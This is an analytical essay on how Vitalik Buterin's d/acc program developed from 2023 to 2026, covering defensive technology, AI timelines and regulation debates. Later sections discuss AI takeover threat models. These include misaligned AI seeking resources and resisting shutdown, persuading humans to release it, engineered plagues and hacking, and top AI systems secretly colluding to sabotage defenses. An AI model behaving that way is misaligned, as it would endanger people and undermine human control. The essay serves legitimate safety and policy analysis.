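# How Vitalik Buterin's d/acc program changed between 2023 and 2025

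## The 2023 essay and the definition of d/acc

d/acc is a program for steering technological progress. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed it on 27 November 2023 in an essay called "My techno-optimism". He wanted people to speed up the technologies that protect against harm, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, and to build them in ways that do not concentrate power. Thirteen months later, on 5 January, he restated the program in *d/acc: one year later* (2025), partly in answer to critics who thought that AI was arriving too fast for protective technology to be enough.

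Buterin created Ethereum at the age of 19. It runs on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together without a central operator. Fortune (2023) ranked it second in the world by value. Buterin and his colleagues have spent years trying to stop any one company or program from dominating the network, and much of his thinking about power draws on that work.

The 2023 essay, about 10,000 words long, began as a reply to the "techno-optimist manifesto" that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published in October 2023. Andreessen called for renewed enthusiasm about technology, praised markets as the means of building it, and attacked what he saw as an ideology of stagnation. His outlook was close to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that had grown quickly over the preceding months. Its members want to speed up all technology, including AI, so that the benefits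 arrive sooner.

Buterin opened the essay with Andreessen and mentioned the crisis at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as a second round of the same quarrel. OpenAI's board had tried to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the employees had threatened to quit en masse. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, read the essay too narrowly, as a specific response to that fight, which it described as one between e/acc and effective altruists, many of whom fear advanced AI. Buterin came back to the board later to argue that five unaccountable people had made key decisions based on secret information. He thought too many plans to save the world involved "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best.

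### From the cost of delay to the case for defense

Buterin agreed with the accelerationists about the value of technology. His main evidence was a chart of life expectancy over the past century. The world wars, the Spanish flu and the Great Leap Forward are visible on it, but the gains from food, sanitation and medicine far outweigh them. He concluded that even a ten-year delay in progress would do enormous harm. He also agreed with e/acc that American drug regulators block or delay too many treatments, and that bioethicists notice deaths caused by experiments more readily than deaths caused by delay.

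Buterin disagreed with Andreessen about whether markets would pick the right technologies unaided. He saw climate change as a major exception to steady improvement, and he looked to older environmental problems for evidence of what works. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels improved because decades of worry about the climate drew in engineers, companies and public money. He argued that new technology often repairs the damage older technology did, but only if people set out to make it do that, so the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. The examples support this conclusion, though in each of them people had time to notice the damage and then repair it.

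Buterin argued for unusual caution about AI. He wrote that most inventions upset societies and leave them better off, but he placed AI in a much smaller class of events, alongside humans surpassing monkeys, because it is a new kind of mind that may overtake the human one. He feared that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people across most intellectual work, might kill everyone or keep humans as pets, and that even less capable systems could let a tiny elite watch and control a whole country. He added that d/acc would still be worth pursuing even if the fears about AI turned out to be largely unfounded.

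The last step links safety to politics through the offense-defense balance, which is how easy the available technology makes it to harm others compared with protecting oneself. Buterin argued that where defense is easy, fewer people die and free government has a better chance. His first example was Switzerland, where mountains make invasion hard, the cantons hold great power, and voters settle major questions by referendum. He added Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where stateless societies long held out against the kingdoms below, and gave the open Eurasian steppe as the opposite case. The historical evidence is thin, since Afghanistan is also mountainous but isn't considered a model of liberal government. Buterin himself gave part of the credit in the Swiss case to good political strategy, so his examples support only the modest claim that easy defense helps.

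His better argument came from an experiment in Ethereum's community. Gitcoin Grants is a funding program that gives projects extra money when many small donors support them. In its fourth round, some of the top earners were Twitter influencers whom part of the community disliked. Donors could signal approval of a project but not harm, so Buterin proposed adding negative contributions in the fifth round, so that a donor could pay a dollar to take money away from someone. Many people hated the idea. He took this as a small example of a general problem. Groups without a central authority can reward people fairly well but handle punishment badly, so even democratic organizations tend to leave punishment to a central board.

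Defensive technology reduces the need to punish people. If computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. If vaccines arrive quickly, health authorities have less reason to punish people for spreading disease. This is the main connection between the defensive and decentralized halves of the program, and it does not depend on terrain.

Buterin acknowledged that the general principle was not new. Effective altruists call it differential technology development, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of the dangerous ones they guard against. He pointed readers to a 2022 exposition by researchers at Oxford. He also accepted that the sorting is imperfect. Nuclear weapons favor attack, while he counted nuclear power as neutral, and a technology may play different roles over different periods. He replied that "freedom" also has unclear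 boundaries, but people still find it a useful idea. That is a fair answer for masks and air filters, but it is less helpful for a program that finds security holes in software, since attackers and defenders want the same tool.

### The four defense domains

Buterin divided defense between the world of atoms and the world of bits. He split defense in the world of atoms by scale, into large-scale physical defense and small-scale biological defense. He split defense in the world of bits by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is, calling it cyber defense when agreement is easy and information defense when it is hard.

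Buterin ranked sturdy infrastructure above missile shields for physical defense. He wrote that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than the blast or the initial radiation. As a wartime example, he cited Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected after the Russian invasion. Starlink is an awkward example for d/acc because a single company controls it.

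For biological defense, Buterin imagined a system that could produce vaccines within a month of a pandemic's start. Automatic monitoring would detect the outbreak, local manufacturers would make a vaccine from an open-source design, and people could take it themselves as a nasal spray. Cleaner indoor air would slow the spread in the meantime. Balvi, a fund financed by an accidental windfall of cryptocurrency in 2021, was already paying for parts of this and required its grantees to work in the open. Buterin hoped that a society with such defenses would never need mandates.

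Stopping fake online accounts is a typical problem in cyber defense. The usual remedies are to collect everyone's identity or block whole countries. Buterin preferred zero-knowledge proofs, which prove cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A passport holder could use one to show a website that she is a unique citizen of some country without revealing which one she is.

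Misinformation falls under information defense, since people disagree about who is spreading it. Buterin admired Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) through which users attach corrections to posts. Its algorithm favors notes that people across the political spectrum approve of, so a large majority on one side cannot vote its own notes to the top. He admitted that some other tools in this group had little to do with defense. Pol.is, for instance, helps a divided community find the points on which its factions agree. He called this "democracy acceleration."

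### What he said about slowing down

Buterin wrote that arguments for slowing technology left him "very uneasy". He considered it risky to slow even one sector, because industries depend on one another. He said he departed from open enthusiasm for progress only with a heavy heart.

Yet polls he had run in the same month suggested the opposite. He asked people to suppose that a technology was too dangerous to leave open to everyone, and to choose between giving one party a monopoly on it and delaying it by ten years for all. He ran nine polls, asking on each of three platforms about a monopoly held by a corporation, a government or a multinational body. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one.

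Buterin conceded that each poll was small but relied on the agreement among them. That agreement is weaker evidence than he suggested, because people who answer a cryptocurrency founder's polls probably distrust central power more than most, and polling on several platforms does not remove this bias if similar people answer on each. The question also left out the option of carrying on as before. The results are therefore clearer evidence that respondents disliked monopoly than that they wanted delay.

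Buterin used them to criticize the AI regulation then under discussion. He thought the public resisted licensing schemes because they would restrict AI development to fewer people. He asked, but did not answer, whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular, perhaps with an exception for biomedicine, if governments also required developers to publish the models they were still allowed to build. In a later passage, he told libertarian readers that d/acc could accept government intervention now, at least where cultural pressure failed, to prevent a much worse loss of freedom later.

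### What he asked of AI developers

The 2023 essay discusses superintelligence separately only near the end. Many people who worry about AI want one international body to develop it. Buterin objected that, in his polls, people did not seem to trust any particular institution with so much power. Opponents of that plan want many companies and countries to build many AIs, so that none can dominate. He doubted that such a balance would hold. It had taken deliberate effort for Ethereum's community to reduce the share of the network running on one program, Prysm, from above 70% to under 45%, and an AI able to improve itself might pull ahead before anyone could organize a similar effort. He favored building AI as tools that extend human thought and eventually merge with it.

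So Buterin asked developers to choose projects such as an image editor in which the artist and the AI revise a picture together, rather than generators that take one instruction and do the rest alone. He also wanted open-source groups with a strong interest in security to lead the work on brain-computer interfaces, because closed companies would otherwise control hardware that reads people's minds.

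Buterin cared about the tone of his request to developers. In his view, the AI safety movement mainly told them to stop, while e/acc told them they were already heroes. He asked them instead to keep building, at a profit, but to be "much more selective and intentional" about what they built. He thought this approach might succeed because it gave developers something to do. His proposal included no limit on model size, no test to pass before release, and no penalty for ignoring it.

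### The reception and the events of 2024

People who agreed on little else praised the essay. Two days after it appeared, Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, credited Buterin with combining many ideas that people often think are in tension. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, said the essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and a well-known account about the dangers of AI had ever reposted with approval.

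Buterin thought people liked the essay because it took two fears seriously at once, that AI might kill everyone and that the effort to control AI might produce a world dictatorship. Wiblin suggested, more cynically, that everybody may have liked it because it never took a side on a question that divides them, whether the good record of technology or the strangeness of AI should decide policy. Buterin answered that policy has more than one dimension, and that he could probably do the most good by influencing what builders build and which incentives officials create. He may well be right about his influence, but his answer doesn't settle which consideration should decide policy.

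In the same conversation, he conceded a related point, calling it a "fair critique" that his long list of defensive technologies matters enormously if advanced AI is fifty years away but looks rather pointless if it is five years away. The 2023 essay has no section on that problem.

Others had started to use the idea. Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, launched a program called "def/acc" for founders of defensive technology companies. Founders received a stipend for twelve weeks of living costs, and the incubator had the option to invest $250,000. Matt Clifford, its co-founder, described defensive acceleration as "building better defensive technology", a phrase that leaves out decentralization.

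The first large gathering came in November 2024 at Devcon, the Ethereum community's biennial conference. The Ethereum Foundation's *Six weeks until Devcon SEA in Bangkok* (2024) advertised a "d/acc Discovery Day" led by Buterin, Vincent Weisser and others, and Devcon (2024) scheduled it for 14 November. Devcon's *d/acc Discovery Day* announced sessions on all four defense domains, brain technology, longevity and decentralized AI. The advance list of speakers included people from Community Notes and the prediction market Polymarket. Buterin set out the program in a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision* (2024), and joined the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado for the *d/acc closing panel* (2024).

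Buterin wrote in the 2025 essay that people from very different fields had taken a real interest in each other's work at the event, and "that alone shows the value of the idea". Their interest shows that the label attracts people, but not that their defenses work, and he was judging an event he had helped to organize. More such days followed. d/acc Day (2025), the hosts' announcement of one planned for Buenos Aires on 19 November, says that he had held them across the world over the past year.

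### The 2025 definition

In 2023 Buterin let the "d" stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential, and told readers to think of defense first. In the 2025 essay he joined all four in one phrase, "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", and insisted on the combination. He had a practical reason to be stricter, since some people were by then calling themselves d/acc while describing their focus as "OFFENSE".

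Buterin explained the definition by removing one element at a time and asking what goes wrong. Without defense, d/acc becomes a decentralized version of e/acc, an attitude he saw in much of the enthusiasm for "decentralized AI". This approach may prevent a dictatorship by whichever group one fears. But when attack is easier than defense, the danger of catastrophe never goes away, and sooner or later somebody offers protection and stays in charge permanently. In his view, spreading AI widely also does nothing to stop humans as a whole from losing power to AIs.

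Without decentralization, a central authority keeps everyone safe by controlling them. Buterin's extreme example was a hypothetical world in which each person wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. He counted secrecy in the food and vaccine industries as a mild form of the same thing. He objected that the danger often comes from the central authority itself, and cited Covid as evidence. Government-funded research may have started the pandemic, he wrote, the World Health Organization (WHO) failed for years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and vaccine mandates caused a lasting political backlash. The origin of the virus remains in dispute, so that example is weaker than the WHO's delay, in which a central body plainly got an important fact wrong for everyone who relied on it.

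Without acceleration, d/acc would become an attempt to slow technology or shrink the economy. Buterin repeated that delay is harmful and added an argument about stability: unless a totalitarian state enforces the slowdown, whoever cheats most cleverly gets ahead. He conceded that restraint has partly worked in some cases, such as European food standards and the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, but said that such strategies "cannot work forever". The nuclear example somewhat weakens his case, since those limits have held fairly well for more than half a century. His argument is much stronger against a permanent slowdown than against a delay of a year or two.

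The resulting test for a d/acc tool is whether it keeps people safe "without assuming that 'the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge'". Buterin illustrated this with a hypothetical pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers receive an update for the new virus within a day or so of its sequencing, hospitals can soon make a vaccine from open-source instructions, and filtered indoor air has already cut transmission. About 60% of people voluntarily wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when they test positive, which is enough to make the outbreak shrink.

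That story comes early in the 2025 essay, after a short review of the year and before the three-way contrast. Buterin then added a third dimension, "survive vs thrive", to his chart of technologies and turned to AI safety, short timelines and regulation, which he called the hard question. He gave his reasons for caution about new rules, considered legal liability for AI harms, proposed a way to pause industrial AI hardware, and explained which defenses could block an AI takeover. He then discussed the role of cryptocurrency and the funding of open-source projects, and closed with the outlook for the coming decades. In 2023 he had described the dangers of AI before introducing d/acc and had left superintelligence until near the end, whereas in 2025 he defined d/acc first and discussed AI regulation in the middle of the essay.

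## Short AI timelines and the case for slowing dangerous development

The critics Buterin took most seriously came from the AI safety community. They argued that defenses such as vaccines, clean air and secure software, which they did not oppose, would take too long to build. As he retold the argument in his 2025 essay, half a century would be enough time, but AGI (AI about as capable as humans across most intellectual work) looked likely within three years, and superintelligence within another three. Counting from January 2025, that means AGI by around the start of 2028 and superintelligence by around the start of 2031.

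The argument runs as follows:

1. AGI will arrive in about three years, and superintelligence about three years later.
2. The defenses in Buterin's program will take longer than that to build and spread.
3. Losing to a superintelligence could be permanent, so people might get no second attempt.
4. Speeding up protective technology is therefore not enough. Governments must also slow the dangerous kind, even if the rules upset powerful people.

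Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his 2023 essay. He admitted that he had offered no specific strategy to "slow down the bad", only "vague appeals to not build risky forms of superintelligence". He was right, since everything the essay asked of developers was voluntary. A drawing near the start of the essay helps explain his reluctance. It shows a traveler with a good path and a bad path ahead and a bear behind, so standing still is dangerous too.

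### How soon superintelligence might arrive

Toward the end of the 2025 essay, Buterin wrote that superintelligence might take five years or fifty, which would put it between 2030 and 2055. The critics' date of 2031 is near the early end of that range, but he did not adopt their dates. He also included a chart from Zuzalu, a 2023 gathering in Montenegro, to show how widely people's estimates differ.

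By late 2026 some prominent people in the field were talking as though the shorter timelines were right. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as writing that "superintelligence is arriving" and that humanity's choices over the next year would have great consequences. He thought coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Hinton's deadline was for legislation and Wang gave no date, so neither statement is quite a forecast. Wang also seemed to be reacting to a claimed, still unverified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics.

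In *My AI Opinions*, the essayist Scott Alexander gives odds for one part of the critics' claim, the three-year gap between AGI and superintelligence. He measures the gap from when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when AI is obviously smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields, though not necessarily the same system in each field. He puts a 25% chance on a gap of less than one year, 50% on less than four years and 75% on less than ten. On those odds, a gap of three years or less is somewhat less likely than not, but a gap of less than one year would be worse for d/acc than anything in the critics' argument.

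AI timelines depend partly on how people define AGI. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin guessed that future historians would date the start of roughly human-level AI to 2022 or 2023. He thought that was when AI began to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Alexander starts counting only when AI can do nearly all office work. Two people using these standards could agree about what every existing system can do and still disagree by many years about when AGI arrived.

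Others, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, think the whole sequence is mistaken. Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that increases from animals to humans to machines. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. He adds that Pinker has been doubting further progress since 2019, around the time of GPT-2. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can rank AI systems, but he gives no date for when they will pass humans. Pinker's point about experiments is relevant to timelines, because a machine that has to wait for drug trial results cannot improve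 medicine as fast as it can think.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* dismisses runaway superintelligence as a science-fiction trope that no realistic understanding of the technology supports. But the article calls for independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. So a person can reject short timelines and still want stricter rules than Buterin proposed in 2023.

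*Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026) is an essay by a writer who once feared AI, grew skeptical after GPT-4 because the models wrote and reasoned badly, and by September 2026 wanted voters and politicians to take control immediately. It cites that summer's events, in which AI solved a few of the greatest open problems in mathematics and rogue systems committed at least 20 felonies. One person's change of mind proves little, but the mathematical results are hard to reconcile with a stall in progress. The early end of Buterin's range looks considerably more plausible than it did when he wrote, although this evidence doesn't rule out the late end.

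### Whether defenses could be ready in time

The critics have a stronger case about how slowly defenses spread. A software update can reach millions of computers in a day, but air filters have to be installed one building at a time. In most of the futures he considers, Alexander expects AI of roughly human ability to still be spreading through the economy when superhuman AI arrives. If companies are that slow to adopt software that makes them money, they will probably be slower still to buy protection against a plague that has not happened.

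Buterin's best answer came in July 2025, when he responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues. In one of its endings, nobody works out how to make AI systems loyal, and the systems take over. Technology advances so fast in the scenario that by 2030 the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms. Buterin replied that such fast progress would also help defenders, because the second-strongest AI could surely fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by the same date.

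Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, conceded that a rival company with a friendly AI could put such defenses in place quickly. But he doubted that the rival would exist, because he expected power to be too concentrated by then, and he feared that a defender six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson thought a six-month lag would matter much less if an AI takeover also had to wait years for physical infrastructure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime campaigner on the dangers of AI, doubted that people would build the defenses. He pointed out that even after Covid, governments had not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invested massively in defenses.

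Besides enough time, fast defenses depend on a trustworthy AI nearly as capable as the most advanced ones and on people willing to use it for protection. Buterin showed that his program could still work if timelines are short, but he gave little reason to expect that such an AI would exist or that people would use it this way.

### What slowing down would achieve

The critics' case rests largely on the possibility of a permanent loss. Unlike damage to the ozone layer, a mistake that killed everyone would leave nobody to repair it. The critics need only show that such a loss is possible, so pointing out that present systems are safe is not enough to answer them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that today's systems cannot make humanity lose control. If that is right, the danger lies in the future, but the finding does not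 show how far off it is.

Buterin feared that attempts to control AI could lead to a world dictatorship. Such a dictatorship might be as hard to undo as an AI takeover, so anyone who fears irreversible mistakes has a reason to prefer ways of slowing AI that people can later abandon.

Slowing AI development also risks slowing the wrong things. The Persuasion article points out that an AI able to design a deadly virus might also design a universal vaccine, and that a ban would prevent both. This objection is especially strong against d/acc, because Buterin listed present-day AI among the tools that would speed up the remaining work. It is weaker against a delay that affects only the most powerful systems, provided that less powerful ones can already help with vaccines and secure code. In the 2024 interview, Buterin liked the idea of rules that exempt any model small enough to run on ordinary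 consumer hardware.

Buterin also worried that if governments acted too early, they would seem to have raised a false alarm, and many people would come to hate the cause. He saw merit in the British government's approach in 2024, which was to regulate little but learn to evaluate models so that it could act sensibly at a critical moment. This approach depends on recognizing that moment, and he acknowledged that nobody knew whether there would be a clear alarm before AGI.

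Even a successful delay would eventually end. Buterin wrote in 2025 that whatever becomes possible on a supercomputer will probably be possible on a laptop five years later, and he called his own regulatory proposals "only temporary stopgaps". In the interview he had asked people who wanted a delay what they would use the time for. His own answer was defensive technology and closer links between humans and machines. This partly meets the objection. If AI timelines are five years, a vaccine network that takes decades to build is little use without a delay, but the extra time is wasted if nobody has started building.

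### Planning for the "least convenient world"

Buterin replied to the critics by asking what regulation he would support if they were right. He called this case "the least convenient world", a phrase for testing a view against the facts that suit it least. In it, the risk from AI is high and the time left may be only five years. He chose legal liability for AI harms and, if he became convinced that something stronger was necessary, an ability to cut the world's computing power temporarily. The five years were a supposition, and later in the same essay he still allowed for fifty.

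Designing policy around a predicted date for superintelligence can make sense even if the date could easily be wrong by decades. As an invented example, suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving in five years and an 80% chance of arriving in fifty. Suppose also that a way to slow AI would reduce the danger in the five-year case but make no difference in the fifty-year case, because defenses would be ready by then.

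| Policy | Chance of disaster if superintelligence takes 5 years | Chance of disaster if it takes 50 years | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build defenses only | 30% | 2% | 7.6% |
| Build defenses and prepare to slow AI | 20% | 2% | 5.6% |

With defenses alone, the overall risk is 0.2 × 30% plus 0.8 × 2%, or 7.6%. The five-year case contributes 6 of those 7.6 percentage points, even though it is only a quarter as likely as the other case. Preparing to slow AI lowers the overall risk by two points. If the preparation did as much harm, through lost progress or abuse of power, as an extra half point of risk, it would still be worthwhile whenever the five-year case had a probability above 5%.

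The answer changes if the preparation itself does enough harm. If that harm equaled three points of extra risk, preparing would make sense only when the five-year case was more likely than 30%, so at 20% it would be a mistake. The calculation therefore supports measures that do little harm until someone uses them, but not slowing technology in general. Buterin's proposals follow the same logic. He argued, for instance, that merely having the ability to pause would do developers little harm before a crisis. Critics of regulation can accept this reasoning and still dispute his estimate of the harm.

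### Buterin's own estimates since 2024

Buterin's earlier statements about his forecasts don't explain why he took up regulation in 2025. When Rob Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in 2024, Buterin lowered his estimate of the probability of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, from around 10% to 8% or 9%. He felt that AI had changed less between March 2023 and March 2024 than in the year before, and that a catastrophe within five years had become less likely.

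Buterin suggested that developers had made a one-time jump when they realized it was worth spending a billion dollars on training instead of a hundred. Wiblin was surprised, since he understood that GPT-4 had cost about $100 million, far less than a large technology company could afford. Buterin also wondered whether fear of AI had made engineers more careful, but said he was not convinced. He therefore lowered his estimate because of an impression of one year's progress, and by the same reasoning the advances of 2026 should raise it again.

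In that interview, Buterin gave an even wider range of timelines than in his January 2025 essay, with some probability on five years, some on fifty and some on five hundred. He left out five hundred in the essay, but both statements were informal, so the difference may mean little. He also gave no new probability of doom in the essay and did not write that he now expected AI sooner. He had already granted the critics' point about five-year timelines in 2024. His policy did change in 2025, when he worked out what he would do about such short timelines.

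Buterin's 8% or 9% is a little below several of the figures Axios collected from other well-known people in September 2026. Hinton gave 10–20%, Elon Musk around 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10–25% for a catastrophic outcome. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These people were not all estimating the same event, and Hinton called such numbers wild guesses.

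Wiblin, whose own estimate was close to Buterin's, thought a risk near 10% was almost as inconvenient as it could be. At one in a thousand, he said, the benefits of faster AI would far outweigh the danger, and at one in two it would be crazy to carry on. Buterin compared the problem to Covid. He thought people would have ignored a disease no worse than flu and united against one that killed 45% of its victims, but Covid fell in between and they fought over it.

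His later remarks have not narrowed the range much. In his July 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, he said that his own timelines were longer than 2027 and that longer timelines made his arguments more convincing. Kokotajlo agreed that more time would leave more room for defensive technology. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he again argued for choosing a good direction for AGI over "undifferentiated acceleration". In July 2026 he described two possible futures for AI and, according to the Russian state outlet RT en Español's *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios* (2026), said the two positions started from very different assumptions about how fast and how far the technology would progress.

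### Pausing, racing or quitting

By July 2026, people who feared superintelligence were arguing among themselves about how to slow it. That month, *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) presented a proposal from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. Alexander uses "Plan A" for efforts to bring about a global pause and "Plan C" for what to do without one, according to thezvi's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is the view that companies, their employees and whole countries should stop even if their rivals carry on.

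Alexander supports a pause but thinks it probably won't happen. He worries that SURA would remove the most careful people from the companies where they would be needed if no pause happens. The blogger thezvi answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. They disagree partly about how likely a pause is and partly about whether careful developers could make a race safe.

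EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*, a secondhand summary from December 2026, describes Buterin's objections to a version of Plan C in which safety-minded laboratories try to get ahead, push for a worldwide halt and share the gains afterwards. He argued that several laboratories might adopt this plan and begin to treat one another as threats, each claiming to protect the public. For employees who consider the work too dangerous, he presented SURA as one option, which would mean leaving and publicly explaining why. If the summary is accurate, by 2026 he regarded stopping as a reasonable choice for some developers, although in 2023 he had complained that the AI safety movement mainly told developers to stop.

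## Misaligned AI, military AI and the routes to a takeover

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Buterin argued that misaligned AI is dangerous at greater length in 2023 than in 2025. In the 2025 essay he mostly took the danger as given and asked how an AI would take over and what could stop it. He put AI safety in the middle of that essay and proposed regulation there, but this doesn't show that he had come to take misalignment more seriously.

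### The argument from instrumental convergence

In 2023 Buterin relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate steps useful. He named two, gathering resources and staying safe. For example, a hypothetical AI that proves theorems and another that runs a shipping company could both do more with extra computers, and neither could finish its work if it were switched off. Because the resources are on Earth and people could switch it off, a powerful enough system would have a reason to push people aside even if it didn't hate them. Developers could try to give it the goal of protecting humans, but Buterin wrote that nobody knew how to make such a goal hold up in unexpected situations.

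Buterin thought that even a nuclear war or an artificial pandemic would leave islands of civilization to rebuild, whereas a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors, even on Mars. He called the hypothesis speculative and advised readers to be suspicious of any story with many steps. He still worried "at least a little bit" because the arguments had survived more than a decade of scrutiny. That is modest support, since for most of that decade nobody had a capable AI system to test them on.

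Instrumental convergence explains only why an AI might have a motive to attack. Whether it would attack depends on its chance of winning, which people can change. Buterin did not restate the argument about motives in the 2025 essay, but his defenses are meant to lower an AI's chance of winning.

### The "pets" worry and merging with AI

Buterin's second fear in 2023 did not require the AI to be hostile. He asked people to name a future with superintelligent AI, fictional or not, that they would want to live in. By far the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live in comfort for around 400 years alongside superintelligent machines called Minds. Buterin objected that the Minds run everything and the humans act as their pawns. He found it very hard to imagine a friendly world run by superintelligent AI in which humans are "anything other than pets".

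He didn't expect people to avoid this by keeping the machines obedient, as the crews in Star Trek do. He thought societies that let AI make the decisions would outcompete those that insisted on human control, and that the machines might also persuade people to release them. He asked readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old child, and thought most adults could persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free.

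Buterin's solution was for people to merge with AI gradually. They would first use AI as a tool, then connect to it more closely through technologies such as brain-computer interfaces, which might cut the delay between person and computer from seconds to milliseconds. Later steps could include biological improvements to the brain and uploading minds to computers, where people could survive physical harm by keeping backups. The eventual result would be a superintelligence that was part human and part machine. Buterin thought this path might also reduce misalignment, because humans would give feedback at each step instead of leaving high-level planning to the machine.

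His argument against Star Trek also applies to merging. He expected a superintelligent AI to think a thousand times faster than people, so one second of human reflection would be like about 17 minutes for the AI, however fast the connection is. Competition would therefore still favor whoever removed the human from the loop, unless people sped up the brain itself. The early stages of merging may be good for users, but only the last and most speculative ones solve the problem he described.

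Rob Wiblin, introducing his 2024 interview with Buterin for 80,000 Hours, said he suspected that merging with AI was a vain hope. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, raised a different problem, which is that brain technology might help against a rogue AI but also give dangerous people new ways to do harm. Buterin had conceded in 2023 that merging would be irreversible and might favor the powerful, but argued that both problems would be worse with AIs that operate independently of humans. That comparison is fair if independent AIs are the only alternative.

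In *d/acc*, Buterin repeated the three stages but admitted that they had felt disconnected from his case for defense. He tried to connect them by suggesting that brain-computer interfaces could help with information defense by letting people communicate their thoughts and intentions in more detail. The connection is weak, because a device that writes to the brain would also be excellent for manipulating people. His position on merging had hardly changed, but he now included merging in the program.

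### Three routes to a takeover

The 2025 essay adds a short list that pairs three ways an AI might take over with three of the defense domains. People need cyber defense against an AI that would hack computers, biological defense against one that would create a plague, and information defense against one that would persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another.

This list makes d/acc relevant to AI safety even if nobody learns to read an AI's goals from its internals. Clean indoor air protects people from airborne pathogens, whether they come from nature, a careless laboratory, a terrorist or a hostile AI. People don't need to identify the attacker first, or determine whether a seemingly friendly AI is hiding something.

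The three routes to a takeover cover only three of the four defense domains, leaving out physical force. A superintelligence that controlled weapons or robots might not need a plague. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin acknowledged that his biological defenses would not stop tiny killer drones, but thought it was clearer how to defend against those symmetrically. He gave no details, which is a notable gap because he considers militaries the most likely source of disaster.

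That July reply contains his fullest defense of the other three routes. In one ending of the *AI 2027* scenario, an AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases and sends machines after the survivors. Buterin estimated that better air could cut transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, rapid warning of infection by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. These multiply to a factor of 18, near the top of his overall range of 10 to 20. He wrote that this reduction would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

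The claim about measles holds only near the top of the range. In a population without immunity, one case of measles typically infects 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold reduction lowers that to between 0.7 and 1, so the outbreak would shrink or barely sustain itself. After a tenfold reduction, it would still be between 1.2 and 1.8, and the outbreak would grow. The factors may also overlap, since filtering office air does little to reduce spread from someone who is already quarantining at home.

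Buterin argued that a high probability of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position, though he did not claim that people would win such a war comfortably. If an AI has 90% of what it could ever gain and would lose all of it in a failed attack, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 90%. If it has only 10%, it should attack at any chance above 10%. Deterrence is therefore weakest against an AI with little to lose, such as one whose developers are about to switch it off.

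He argued that cyber defenders have the advantage in the long run. An attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder would at first find many holes, but once everyone has such tools, developers can find the bugs before they release the software. He supported this partly with a trend line from an AI-generated survey of bug rates, which is poor evidence. His better argument is that if 100 million superintelligent copies cannot write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, then superintelligence is much less powerful than the scenario assumes. However, a long-run advantage doesn't help defenders during the transition, when attackers may have the tools first.

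The three defenses also depend on one another. Buterin wrote that the biological defenses work only if local authorities control physical security, the AI cannot disable their systems all at once, and it has not convinced people that defending themselves is pointless. In 2024 he had argued that strong defense in some domains can compensate for a domain where attack is easy. His later conditions suggest instead that a failure of cyber or information defense can cause the biological defenses to fail too.

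### Whether defense needs an aligned AI

These defenses restrict a misaligned AI's actions without changing its goals. Buterin never offered them as a replacement for alignment research. In July 2025 he still considered that research worthwhile, except where it ends up making AI more capable. The disagreement is about how well the defenses can work if that research fails.

Buterin wanted individuals to have AI systems on their own devices that are "explicitly loyal to them". Kokotajlo replied that nobody in the disastrous version of *AI 2027* would know how to build such a system. In the discussion that followed, Abram Demski added that people would be relying on AI to invent the defenses, and that if the best systems were secretly cooperating, they could fail to produce the crucial defenses or produce poor versions of them.

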